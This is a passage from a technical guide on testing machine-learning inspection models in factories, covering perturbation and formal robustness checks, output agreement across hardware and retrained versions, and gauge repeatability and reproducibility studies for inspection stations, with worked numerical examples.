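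The choice between worst-case and random perturbations also affects training. In *PRBench*, which covers 229 models, training on worst-case perturbations usually improved robustness to both kinds, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. Training aimed at random perturbations preserved more clean accuracy but gave less protection against worst cases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problem, a model can be robust to nearly all perturbations with almost no loss of normal performance. In a plant that faces no attacker, worst-case training could therefore lead to more false rejects and missed defects in normal operation.

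On a closed production line, where outsiders cannot alter the images, a pixel-by-pixel worst-case test is better used as a warning than as a pass mark. The test takes little compute, and if two versions of a model perform equally well on realistic tests, the one that withstands it better is the safer choice. Searching only over disturbances that the plant can produce, such as changes in brightness, blur and camera position, gives a more relevant worst case. The pixel-by-pixel test matters more if outsiders can alter the images, for instance if a supplier submits its own inspection pictures and is paid for every part that passes.

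### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input within stated limits, including untested ones. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard describes three steps: defining the network exactly, writing the requirement as a mathematical statement, and running a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

Interval bounds are the simplest such method. They replace each number in the network with a range and carry the ranges through the calculation. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two neurons:

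- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- score = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The station rejects a part if its score is at least 0.05. A scratched part has *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, so *h*₁ is 0.5, *h*₂ is 0.1 and the score is 0.4. The station must still reject the part when both inputs change by up to a given amount.

| | Inputs change by up to 0.05 | Inputs change by up to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
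| *x*₁ | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| *x*₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| *h*₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| *h*₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Score | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Result | Proved | Inconclusive |

In the first column, the bounds guarantee a score of at least 0.2, so no change of up to 0.05 can make the station accept the part. This covers infinitely many inputs with a few lines of arithmetic. In the second column, the lower bound of 0 is below the threshold, but the lowest possible score is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest *h*₁, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 0.7, with the highest *h*₂, which occurs only when *x*₁ = 0.9.

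Splitting the range fixes this. For *x*₁ between 0.7 and 0.8, the lower bound is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and for *x*₁ between 0.8 and 0.9 it is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Both bounds are above 0.05, so the requirement also holds for changes of up to 0.10. If the threshold were 0.25, the inputs 0.7 and 0.4 would be a counterexample, because they give a score of 0.2.

In a real network, the bounds get looser with every layer, and the number of pieces an exact method has to examine can grow exponentially. Khedher and colleagues consider formal evaluation very difficult or even impossible for complex models and high-dimensional data, and they find that methods for time series are not yet advanced enough. Webb and colleagues report that one method for certifying images ran out of memory on a small digit classifier when they raised the limit on changes to each pixel from 0.1 to 0.2. Tools have improved since then,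 and teams compare them in a regular competition, but according to the ISO/IEC standard, scale is still a problem and the self-attention layers of transformers are the hardest part to verify.

A second obstacle is that some requirements are hard to write as formulas. A tester can formalize "the verdict on this picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than two grey levels", but not "the station rejects every scratched part". Proofs about pictures are therefore usually local, covering only small changes to a given picture.

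A small soft sensor is a much better candidate for formal proof. It may have only six inputs, each with a physical meaning and a known range, so an engineer can state a requirement for the whole domain of use. For example, the moisture estimate should never rise by more than 0.5 points when one thermocouple reads up to 2 °C too high. A proof would cover every combination of readings within the ranges, but it wouldn't show that the estimates are accurate.

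Khedher and colleagues recommend formal evaluation first, and attacks where it is not feasible. But they also advise starting with attacks when a proof would take a lot of computation, since a network that fails under attack needs improvement before anyone tries to prove it robust. For most plants, starting with attacks makes more sense.

### Predicting combinations with TestifAI

Real disturbances often occur three or four at a time. Three perturbations at six levels each give 216 combinations. TestifAI, a tool by Arif and colleagues, runs the 91 combinations with at most two active perturbations and predicts the results for the other 125.

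For every picture in those 91 tests, TestifAI records the severities and whether the model was right. It then trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the severities how likely the model is to be right. This saves 58% of the model runs. TestifAI also stops a test early if results hardly differ between successive batches of 100 pictures, which raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on four of five public benchmarks. With four perturbations, only 171 of the 1,296 settings involve fewer than three, so the saving is 87% even without early stopping.

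More than 90% of the predictions for individual settings were within 10 percentage points of the measured result, but this includes the settings used to train the forest. The average error reached 10.9 points on one benchmark when all three perturbations were at severity level 3 or higher. At those severities, a plant that needs a 90% detection rate could not rely on a prediction of 92%.

The forest's predictions are averages of the test results it was trained on, so it can't predict a score below the lowest one among the single and paired tests. If no pair brings the detection rate below 60%, the forest will never predict 35% for three perturbations together, even if that is the true rate. Arif and colleagues suggest adding a few tests with three perturbations where users suspect such effects. These tests should always include the harshest combination that the plant considers realistic.

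### Choosing by risk and budget

The table gives estimated computing times for the scratch station's 50 scratched parts, assuming one picture per part and 20 milliseconds per model run. Running many pictures at once on a graphics processor would shorten all the times.

| What the plant wants to know | Method | Time | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do three disturbances combine? | TestifAI, 91 settings | 1.5 minutes | Severity levels and labels |
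| Can tiny pixel changes flip a verdict? | PGD, 40 steps | 2 minutes | Access to the model's internals |
| What do the failures look like? | Search with PROBE's budget, one run | 5.6 hours | Scores and realistic limits |
| Is the failure probability near one in a million? | Multilevel splitting | 5.8 days | Scores and a realistic distribution |
| Does any failure exist within these limits? | Formal verification | Unpredictable | The full model, preferably small, and a formula |

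If an escape costs little more than a replacement part, the combined test and one overnight search are probably enough. Engineers can repair what the search finds, retrain the model and search again with new random seeds.

If an escape could injure someone, the plant also needs to estimate the probability of failure. It can save much of the six days by running the search first and using splitting only on parts where the search found no failure, since the other parts already need attention. Part of the budget should still go towards collecting more scratched parts, because even an estimated failure probability of one in a million per picture can't replace them.

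Formal verification is worth its cost mainly for small models that control something directly, such as a soft sensor that sets a dryer's temperature. For a large image model, spending the same money on a second camera or a simple independent check usually improves safety more.

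## Checking that outputs agree across runs, hardware and model versions

A plant usually tests a model on one computer, installs it on several others and later replaces it with a retrained version. The model's output for the same image can change at each step. To measure how often this happens, a tester needs a frozen model and stored images, so that the part, lighting and camera cannot vary. Photographing the parts again is a separate test of the whole station.

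Some models use random numbers even after training. *Flow Mismatching* (2026) describes an anomaly detector that draws fresh noise at test time. Over 15 runs of the frozen model on MVTec AD, its image-level AUROC averaged 98.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. Despite this small variation, a part whose score is near the threshold could still get different verdicts on different runs. A plant that uses such a model should derive the random seed from something fixed, such as the image's serial number. If the software sets one seed at start-up, the noise for each image depends on how many images came before it.

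Most inspection models and soft sensors draw no random numbers in use, but their outputs can still differ because of the way computers add.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by an AI company, gives an extreme example, in which 1e20 means 10²⁰:

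- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

The computer keeps about 16 significant digits here, so 0.1 is lost when it is added to a number with 21 digits. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 is kept.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders, and rounding produced 102 different results. A neural network's score depends on a very large number of additions, so changing their order usually changes the score's last few digits.

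### Batch size, processors and software

Thinking Machines found that when a trained model's outputs vary between runs, the cause is rarely differences in the order in which the graphics processor's parallel cores finish, although many engineers believe it is. Multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a graphics processor gives results identical to the last bit.

The usual cause is the batch size, the number of inputs the computer processes together. With a large batch, each core can calculate complete sums for its own share of the inputs. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial sums. A part's score can therefore depend on how many other parts the computer processed with it. If four stations share one computer, the batch size may vary with the traffic on the line.

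Thinking Machines sent the same request 1,000 times to a large language model at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The responses included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

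Small differences between runs grow when a model generates text, because each word influences all later ones. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025) found that two runs with the same seed produced the same text for only about half of the test items. This matters for stations that use models to answer written questions about a picture. Differences don't grow this way in a model that calculates a single defect score, because it doesn't generate a sequence of words.

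The processor and the software library also determine how a computer splits its sums. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on several types of NVIDIA processor. The outputs were identical to the last bit, even on separate cards of the same type, whenever the processor type, software, number format, batch size and division of work between processors stayed the same. The one exception was a routine for some compressed models in which cores added to a shared total in whatever order they finished.

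Major updates to the calculation library shifted the models' internal values by 1% to 5%, while minor firmware differences changed nothing. Number format had the largest effect, and batch size had one of the smallest.

### Number formats

The standard 32-bit format keeps about seven significant decimal digits. To save time and memory, engineers often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three. Near 0.50, it can represent 0.4980, 0.5000 and 0.5039, but nothing in between. If the scratch station stored its scores this way, a score of 0.4995 would round up to 0.5000, and the station would reject the part instead of accepting it.

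An 8-bit integer format (INT8) saves even more, and integers add up exactly in any order as long as the total fits into the available space. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, tested this by running a small image classifier on 1,000 pictures, using four Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers).

With 32-bit numbers and the standard calculation software, all four computers gave identical outputs, although they had three different processor designs. Switching to other calculation software on one of them changed the output for every picture but did not change any labels. With INT8, the outputs were identical on every computer and with both kinds of software. Two larger image models also gave identical INT8 outputs on two of the computers.

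However, INT8 does not always make outputs agree. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) swapped one INT8 multiplication routine for another in language models without changing the graphics processor. In the smaller of the two models, each routine reproduced its own texts exactly after a restart, but in the largest comparison the two routines produced different texts for all 64 prompts.

The integer sums are exact, so the differences arose afterwards, when the routines multiplied the sums by fractional scale factors and rounded the results. When Chen changed the scale factors of the weights to powers of two, which alter only a number's exponent, the texts agreed completely. The image models on the Raspberry Pis probably avoided the problem because they rounded their values back to 8-bit integers after every layer, which removes tiny differences before they can spread.

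Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also identify an exception on some x86 processors, the type used in most industrial PCs. An intermediate INT8 total can hit a 16-bit limit on these processors, so results may differ between processors. Converting a model to INT8 also changes its scores, so the plant has to repeat its accuracy and perturbation tests on the converted model.

### The reference-set test

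A plant can check all of this with a fixed set of inputs, which it runs on every device that will use the model:

1. Choose the reference set. For the scratch station, this could be the 1,000 test pictures plus 200 production pictures with scores close to 0.50, where flips are most likely. Report the two groups separately, because the second is not typical of production.
2. Store each picture as the camera saved it, and also as the array of numbers that enters the model. If the outputs agree for the arrays but not for the camera files, the difference comes from decoding or resizing the picture.
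3. Run the set on the approved computer, one picture at a time, and save the raw scores with all their digits.
4. Repeat the run on the same computer at least 20 times, including restarts and fresh installations.
5. Run the set on every target device and with every batch size that can occur, changing one thing at a time. Log which calculation software actually ran.
6. Compare the raw scores with those of the first run, then count the flips and look up the margin of each part that flipped.

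The log in step 5 guards against a mistake that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra made in an early run. They requested a different kind of calculation software, and the system accepted the request but silently used the standard software. They had therefore compared the standard software with itself, so they excluded the result.

Here are some invented results for the 1,000 test pictures:

| Change from the first run | Largest change in score | Flips |
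|---|---|---|
| None, 20 repeats | 0 | 0 |
| Batch of eight instead of one | 0.000003 | 0 |
| Different graphics processor | 0.00002 | 0 |
| bfloat16 instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.006 | 1 |
| Different software for resizing pictures | 0.09 | 7 |

Comparing raw scores reveals much more than counting flips. If none of the 1,000 pictures flips, the flip rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the 3/*n* rule, which is 150 parts a day on a line that makes 50,000. Repeating the run 20 times doesn't lower this limit, because it adds no new pictures.

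The margins give a better estimate, and the tester needs no labels to calculate it. Suppose 80 of a day's 50,000 archived parts score within 0.006 of the threshold. If the switch to bfloat16 never moves a score by more than 0.006, only those 80 can flip. If their scores are spread evenly over that range, and the changes are spread evenly between −0.006 and +0.006, about a quarter will flip, or 20 parts a day.

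A tolerance for raw scores is useful too, but it can't replace the count of flips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, treat two outputs *a* and *b* as equivalent if

|*a* − *b*| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |*b*|.

For a score of about 0.50, this allows a difference of 0.00055. If a part scores 0.5003 on one station's computer and 0.4999 on another's, the two scores pass the check, even though one station rejects the part and the other accepts it.

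### How often devices disagree

Wen and colleagues assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on five makes of processor. Outputs agreed with those from NVIDIA's processor for 99.8% of models on AMD's processor, 99.6% on Intel's, 95% on Huawei's and 86% on Apple's. These results suggest that moving to a less common processor requires more testing, but they don't predict the agreement rate for an inspection model, because the models were artificial and their inputs random.

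Some of the differences came from software bugs. On Apple's processor, for example, some common operations silently turned invalid values into zeros. A soft sensor with a missing reading could therefore report a fault on one computer and a plausible estimate on another, so its reference set should include missing readings.

The most thorough comparison is *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026), which tested AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. For each random seed, the model produces five candidate structures and ranks them by a score. Pazienza ran it on two generations of Google's TPU processors, three NVIDIA graphics processors and an Intel processor. The table shows how often changing a setting put a different candidate first in 300 predictions, with the same inputs and seeds. "Recompiling" means translating the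 model into processor instructions again.

| Comparison | Different candidate ranked first |
|---|---|
| Recompiling on the same TPU, either generation | 0% |
| Recompiling on the same NVIDIA L4 | 7.3% |
| Older TPU and newer TPU | 18.0% |
| Newer TPU and L4 | 20.7% |
| Newer TPU and L4 with its deterministic setting on | 21.0% |
| Newer TPU and L4, main network in 32-bit with the most precise multiplication | 0.3% |

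The deterministic setting made the L4 repeat its own results exactly but brought them no closer to the TPU's. A model that its supplier calls deterministic may therefore still give different results on two types of computer. More precise arithmetic almost removed the difference between the two, but only when Pazienza changed both the number format and the precision of the multiplications.

Most of the changes had little practical effect. When a different candidate ranked first, the bound molecule typically lay only 0.18 ångströms (0.018 nanometres) from its previous position. Switching between the TPUs changed whether the result was correct in 3.7% of predictions, compared with about 10% for a new random seed.

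Small margins explain most flips in all these studies. Pazienza divided the predictions into fifths by margin and found that the top candidate differed between the two TPUs in 38% of those in the smallest-margin fifth and 7% of those in the largest. In Chen's experiment, the two INT8 routines produced different next word fragments in 34% of the cases in the smallest-margin tenth, and never when the margin was large.

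In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and changed one setting at a time. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped no labels. With bfloat16, it moved some probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, and the few labels that flipped had small margins. Such a change could affect a plant that uses the probability itself, for instance to decide which parts an inspector should recheck, even if no label flips.

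One setting also flipped labels that had wide margins. To process texts of different lengths together, the software pads the shorter ones with blanks. In two families of models, the blanks went in front and changed the position number of every word, so the models received different inputs. About one label in five flipped in those comparisons. Flips with wide margins therefore suggest that the input has changed, and the tester should check how the data was prepared before attributing the flips to the processor. A model that reads sensor records of varying length could have the same problem.

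A part's result can also depend on the other pictures in its batch, because some INT8 software recalculates its scale factor for each batch. One unusually bright picture could then change the rounding of all the others, which a fixed scale avoids. In the most sensitive group of classifiers, switching from a fixed scale to a recalculated one flipped 4 of 192 labels.

Perturbation test results seem to carry over well between devices. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) took 25,820 perturbed inputs that had changed a speech model's answer and reran them on a CPU and a GPU. The two gave the same answer for 25,794 of them, or 99.9%. The scores typically differed by about a millionth, but the largest difference was 1.19, so the largest difference in a small reference set can be much smaller than the largest in production. The test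 left out perturbations that had not changed the answer, some of which might have changed it on the other processor.

A tester can search for such disagreements with methods like those for finding rare failures. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for small changes to medical images that left a model's answer correct on one processor but made it wrong when several processors shared the work. For models that read only images, they found such changes for 21% to 43% of the images, depending on the model and the software. Because the search was targeted, these rates don't measure how often ordinary images would get different answers.

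Heat maps that show operators where a defect might be can also differ between devices. In *Deciding Without Pointing*, Lee (2026) studied a model that judges inspection pictures and recalculated attention maps from its final component, which gives the verdict. Hiding the picture from this attention changed no verdict, although people often read such maps as showing where a model looked. Lee reports only averages over several maps because individual maps are numerically fragile across devices. If two stations show operators such maps, the reference-set test should compare the maps too.

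### What identical outputs cost

Thinking Machines measured how much a language model slows down when its results are made independent of batch size. The standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first version with a fixed order of addition took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed.

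Cankaya suggests recording the batch size instead, which adds one number per calculation. Anyone checking a result later can then repeat it exactly at full speed. However, two identical pictures can still get different scores if the model processes them in batches of different sizes.

An inspection station can often avoid the problem by always processing one image at a time. If a part arrives every second and the model needs 20 milliseconds, the station gains nothing from larger batches. If one computer serves many stations, the engineer can fix the batch size and fill unused slots with blank images.

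The need for exact agreement depends on how close scores fall to the decision threshold and on the rules that apply. A difference of 0.00002 in the score will almost never change a verdict, but a draft pharmaceutical rule would require determinism for some uses of a model.

### Churn after retraining

Retraining usually changes far more verdicts than a new processor does. Accuracy puts only loose limits on churn, the share of cases on which the old and new versions disagree. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), one version is right on 90% of cases and the next on 91%. Churn can then range from 1%, if the new version makes no new mistakes, to 19%, if the two versions have no mistakes in common. For accept-or-reject verdicts, churn always lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum.

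With more than two versions, the tester can calculate each part's pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen versions give it the same verdict. If seven of ten versions reject a part and three accept it, 21 of the 45 possible pairs agree on rejecting it and 3 agree on accepting it, so pairwise agreement is 24/45, or 53%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) rescales this figure so that 0 means the greatest possible disagreement and 1 means that all versions agree.

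Researchers trained 1,500 medical image models, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. Within each group, the models differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Statistical tests could hardly distinguish the accuracies of models in the same group, yet the share of images on which at least one model disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2% to 50%. This measure is strict because it counts an image even if only one of the 50 models disagrees.

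### When disagreement equals the error rate

Lockfisch and colleagues also describe the generalization disagreement equality, in which the expected disagreement between two independently trained models equals their expected error rate if the models are well calibrated as a group.

Retrained models are calibrated if, among the parts that a given share of them reject, the same share is defective. For example, if 70% of the models reject each part in a certain group, 70% of the parts in that group should be defective. A randomly chosen model then rejects a good part with probability 0.7 × 0.3 and accepts a defective one with probability 0.3 × 0.7, so its error rate is 0.42. Two randomly chosen models disagree when one rejects a part and the other accepts it, which also has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The same argument works for any split of the votes, so the overall error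 rate of a randomly chosen model equals the overall rate at which two such models disagree.

If a line makes 50,000 parts a day and its model is wrong on 2% of them, the result predicts that retraining will change the verdict on about 1,000 parts a day, although accuracy stays the same. Each version makes 1,000 mistakes a day, and 500 of these are on the same parts. The new version corrects the old version's other 500 mistakes and makes 500 new ones. Without the calibration condition, the number of changed verdicts could be anything from 0 to 2,000.

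The condition can easily fail in a factory. If 5% of parts are defective, versions that all accept every part never disagree, but each has an error rate of 5%. More realistically, all versions may miss the same kind of faint scratch because the training images had no examples of it. In both cases, churn is lower than the error rate.

Data on chemical compounds and materials suggest that the equality predicts somewhat too much churn. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained small networks on redrawn samples of the same training data. On nine datasets, the accuracy of two retrained models differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but 8.0% to 21.8% of their predictions differed. The churn was between 0.52 and 0.77 times the average error rate on every dataset. At those ratios, the line above would have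 about 520 to 770 changed verdicts a day instead of 1,000.

### Retrained soft sensors

For a model that returns a number, the equivalent of churn is the average squared difference between the estimates of two versions. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, relate this difference to the mean squared errors (MSE) of the two versions and of their average:

squared difference = 2 × (MSE of version 1 + MSE of version 2 − 2 × MSE of their average).

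Suppose two versions of a moisture sensor each have an MSE of 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, and averaging their estimates lowers the MSE to 0.03. The mean squared difference between their estimates is 2 × (0.04 + 0.04 − 0.06) = 0.04, so the two versions typically differ by 0.2 points. If averaging had not lowered the error, the versions would have agreed on every batch.

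The equation leads to a practical rule for stacking, which trains *k* models and combines their estimates in a weighted sum. If two teams build such stacks independently, the expected squared difference between the stacks' estimates is at most four times the improvement in MSE from doubling *k*. For example, if eight models reach an MSE of 0.031 and 16 reach 0.030, two independent stacks of eight should typically differ by no more than √(4 × 0.001) ≈ 0.06 points. Eaton and colleagues recommend doubling the number of models until the error on held-out data stops falling noticeably. Following this rule makes retrained versions agree, but it cannot remove a bias they share, such as one from a faulty laboratory analyser.

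### Reducing churn

Prastalo and Jablonka found that bagging with five networks cut churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset without reducing accuracy. In bagging, an engineer draws several samples from the training data with replacement, trains a network on each and averages their outputs.

Their own method, twin-bootstrap, trains two networks together on different samples and penalises disagreement between them. It used the same amount of computation as bagging with two networks and reduced churn by a further 45% in the median case. On the dataset they used to develop it, churn fell from 16.1% to 5.7%.

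Three popular methods that keep the data sample fixed did not reliably reduce churn: averaging five networks with different starting values, averaging predictions while randomly switching off parts of one network, and averaging a network's weights from different points in training. Depending on the method and dataset, the change in churn ranged from −22% to +12.5%.

These results come from small networks trained on 304 to 4,658 examples, with error rates between 13% and 28%. Results may differ for an inspection model with a 2% error rate. Bagging also takes longer in production, since a station that averages five networks needs 100 milliseconds per picture instead of 20 unless it can run them in parallel.

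Plants can also use disagreement between models to decide which parts people should check. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and sending a case to an expert when the models don't agree enough. Prastalo and Jablonka used only one extra retrained model and ranked the test cases by how much its predictions differed from those of the model in use. The top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the cases that flipped after other retrainings. Rechecking 30% of 50,000 parts would be impractical, but a plant with a more accurate model could probably recheck a much smaller share.

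### What factory data show about training seeds

There seems to be no published count of how many individual factory parts get a different verdict when an engineer retrains a model with a different random seed. The available figures are mostly averages.

*What Remains Normal?* (2026) trained two kinds of anomaly detector with three seeds on three sets of inspection images. The standard deviation of the defect-location score between seeds was at most 0.03 percentage points for the memory-bank detector and between 0.11 and 0.39 points for the reconstruction detector. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) also used three seeds, for models that classify defects on semiconductor wafers, but its aim was to compare methods of explaining the models' decisions.

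Results on process data can vary much more. *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024) trained two anomaly detectors with 25 seeds on data from a water treatment plant, and the F1 score often changed by more than 5% between seeds. A 3% improvement in a new version of such a model may therefore be due only to a lucky seed.

A plant can measure its own churn without labelling much data. The engineer first retrains the current model on the same data with a new seed, sets the threshold by the same rule, and counts how often the two models disagree on stored production pictures. This count is the churn due to chance. The engineer then compares the current model with the proposed update in the same way. If the seed alone changes 1.0% of verdicts and the update changes 1.1%, the new training data probably made little difference.

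The disagreements also show which version is better. Suppose the current model and the update disagree on 60 of 5,000 pictures. Since every verdict is either accept or reject, exactly one version is wrong on each of the 60, and an inspector needs to judge only those pictures, without knowing which version gave which verdict. If the update is right on 40 and the current model on 20, the difference is (40 − 20)/√60 = 2.6 standard errors, which would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Counting new escapes and new false rejects separately also matters, because an update that corrects 40 false rejects and adds 20 escapes is more accurate but may be worse for the customer.

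## Measuring the repeatability and reproducibility of a complete inspection station

Tests on stored images cover only the computer, but a station also loads, lights and photographs each part, and these steps vary. Manufacturers test ordinary gauges for such variation with a gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) study, in which several operators measure the same parts several times. *AIAG–VDA Convergence* (Lay, 2025) gives the most common study size as 10 parts, three operators and three trials, or 90 measurements.

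An analyst then divides the variance of the results among its sources. JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a guide from a maker of statistics software, lists four:

- real differences between the parts
- repeatability, the scatter when one operator measures one part again
- differences between operators that affect all parts equally
- interaction, meaning differences between operators that appear only on some parts

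JMP counts the last two together as reproducibility.

An automated station has no operator to read a gauge. According to the statistics software maker SAS, a set-up procedure or an environmental condition such as temperature can take the operator's place in the study. A plant with several lines will usually want to compare stations. Fang and Chen (2026), in *Measurement System R&R Analysis for Zero-Inflated Correlated Defect Counts*, list reasons why optical inspection stations disagree even under nominally identical conditions, including differences in illumination, focus, detection thresholds and inspection settings. Station and part can also interact. For example, a lamp placed further to the left at one station may lengthen the apparent edge of parts with a burr but not of other parts.

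### Taking the part out and putting it back

The result of the study depends on what the tester repeats. Here are some invented figures for a station whose model measures the length of a part from a picture:

| What the tester repeats | What can vary | Variance of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model again on the stored picture | The computer's arithmetic | 0 |
| Take another picture without touching the part | Also camera noise and lamp flicker | 0.0001 mm² |
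| Take the part out, put it back and photograph it | Also the part's position and tilt | 0.0004 mm² |

Only the last row describes what happens in production. A tester who stopped at the first row would report perfect repeatability, and one who stopped at the second would miss three quarters of the variance. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) uses the word in the narrow sense. Its validation steps include "repeatability across runs", which refers to running each test three times with fixed random seeds.

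A study of the whole station could go as follows:

1. Choose ten parts from outside the model's training data that cover the range the line produces.
2. Install the same frozen model with the same settings on every station.
3. Calibrate each station, then measure one reference part of known length at least 30 times.
4. Present the ten parts in random order, removing each one after every picture, until every station has measured every part three times.
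5. Save the pictures along with the model's outputs, and keep odd results instead of repeating them.

Vision Systems Design's *Gage R & R Studies in Machine Vision* (2022) calls step 3 a type 1 study and recommends starting with it because it reveals bias. Gauge R&R can't reveal bias, since three stations that all read 0.1 mm too long agree with each other. The random order in step 4 prevents a lamp that is still warming up from creating false differences between parts. An engineer can later use the saved pictures to calculate the repeatability of a retrained model without presenting the parts again, provided the cameras, lamps and fixtures are unchanged.

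### A worked example for a length

Three stations measure ten parts three times each. The analyst calculates four mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences. The mean square for repeats is the variance of the three readings of one part at one station, averaged over all 30 combinations of part and station. The mean square for stations is 30 times the variance of the three station averages, because each average contains 30 readings. Each part average contains nine readings, so the mean square for parts is nine times the variance of the ten part averages. The mean square for interaction is calculated from the variation among the 30 combination averages that remains after subtracting the effects of part and station.

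Each of the larger mean squares also contains some repeat scatter, so the analyst subtracts it:

- repeat variance = 0.0004
- interaction variance = (0.0004 − 0.0004) / 3 = 0
- station variance = (0.0154 − 0.0004) / 30 = 0.0005
- part variance = (0.0823 − 0.0004) / 9 = 0.0091

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of total variance | Share of total spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 0.0004 mm² | 0.020 mm | 4% | 20% |
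| Stations | 0.0005 mm² | 0.022 mm | 5% | 22% |
| Measurement (repeats and stations) | 0.0009 mm² | 0.030 mm | 9% | 30% |
| Parts | 0.0091 mm² | 0.095 mm | 91% | 95% |
| Total | 0.0100 mm² | 0.100 mm | 100% | 100% |

The last column does not sum to 100% because standard deviations, unlike variances, don't add. The usual figure, %GRR, is the measurement standard deviation divided by the total standard deviation, here 0.03/0.10 = 30%. A supplier who quotes the share of the variance instead would correctly report 9% for the same stations.

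A second figure, the precision-to-tolerance ratio, compares the measurement spread with the tolerance, which is the distance between the longest and the shortest permitted part. With a tolerance of 0.6 mm it is

6 × 0.03 / 0.6 = 30%.

The factor 6 covers three standard deviations on either side of the mean. In JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis*, the formula includes only repeatability, which would give 6 × 0.02/0.6 = 20% here. That describes one station fairly but understates the measurement variation in a plant that sends parts to any of three stations.

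#### The customary limits

Lay reports that operating procedures worldwide have adopted a %GRR target below 10%. By the usual convention, 10% to 30% may be acceptable depending on the application and the cost of improvement, and anything above 30% is unacceptable. These limits come from the car industry, through the manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), whose current edition is still the *Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA), Reference Manual Fourth Edition* (2010). The stations in the example are exactly at the upper limit on both figures.

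The German car industry association, VDA, uses a procedure that combines all known sources of uncertainty, not just the two in a gauge study. As Lay describes it, the expanded uncertainty, which is two standard deviations, may take up 15% of the tolerance for the measuring system alone and 30% for the whole measuring process. In the example, the expanded uncertainty is 0.06 mm, so the interval of ±0.06 mm takes up 20% of the tolerance before adding anything for calibration or bias. Lay's own formula counts only one side of the interval and would give 10%. Both are lower than AIAG's 30%, mostly because they count fewer standard deviations, so a contract should specify the formula along with the limit.

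AIAG and VDA are merging their handbooks. The first joint handbook covers failure analysis, and VDA (2026) describes the June 2026 handbook on process control as the second, so the measurement manuals were still separate at that time.

Engineers have applied these limits to learned models, although none was made for them. In *Assessment of quality predictions achieved with machine learning*, Schorr, Bähre and Schütze (2022) used established procedures for measurement capability to judge quality predictions. Lanza and colleagues list %GRR among that framework's indicators.

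#### What to repair first

The variance components show which repair is worth the money:

| Repair | Measurement spread | Precision-to-tolerance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 mm | 30% |
| Average four pictures without moving the part | 0.029 mm | 29% |
| Average four separate presentations | 0.024 mm | 24% |
| Remove the differences between stations | 0.020 mm | 20% |

Averaging four pictures is the easiest fix, but it barely helps because it reduces only the camera noise. Averaging four presentations of each part would slow the line considerably. Aligning the stations helps most and requires no extra work on each part.

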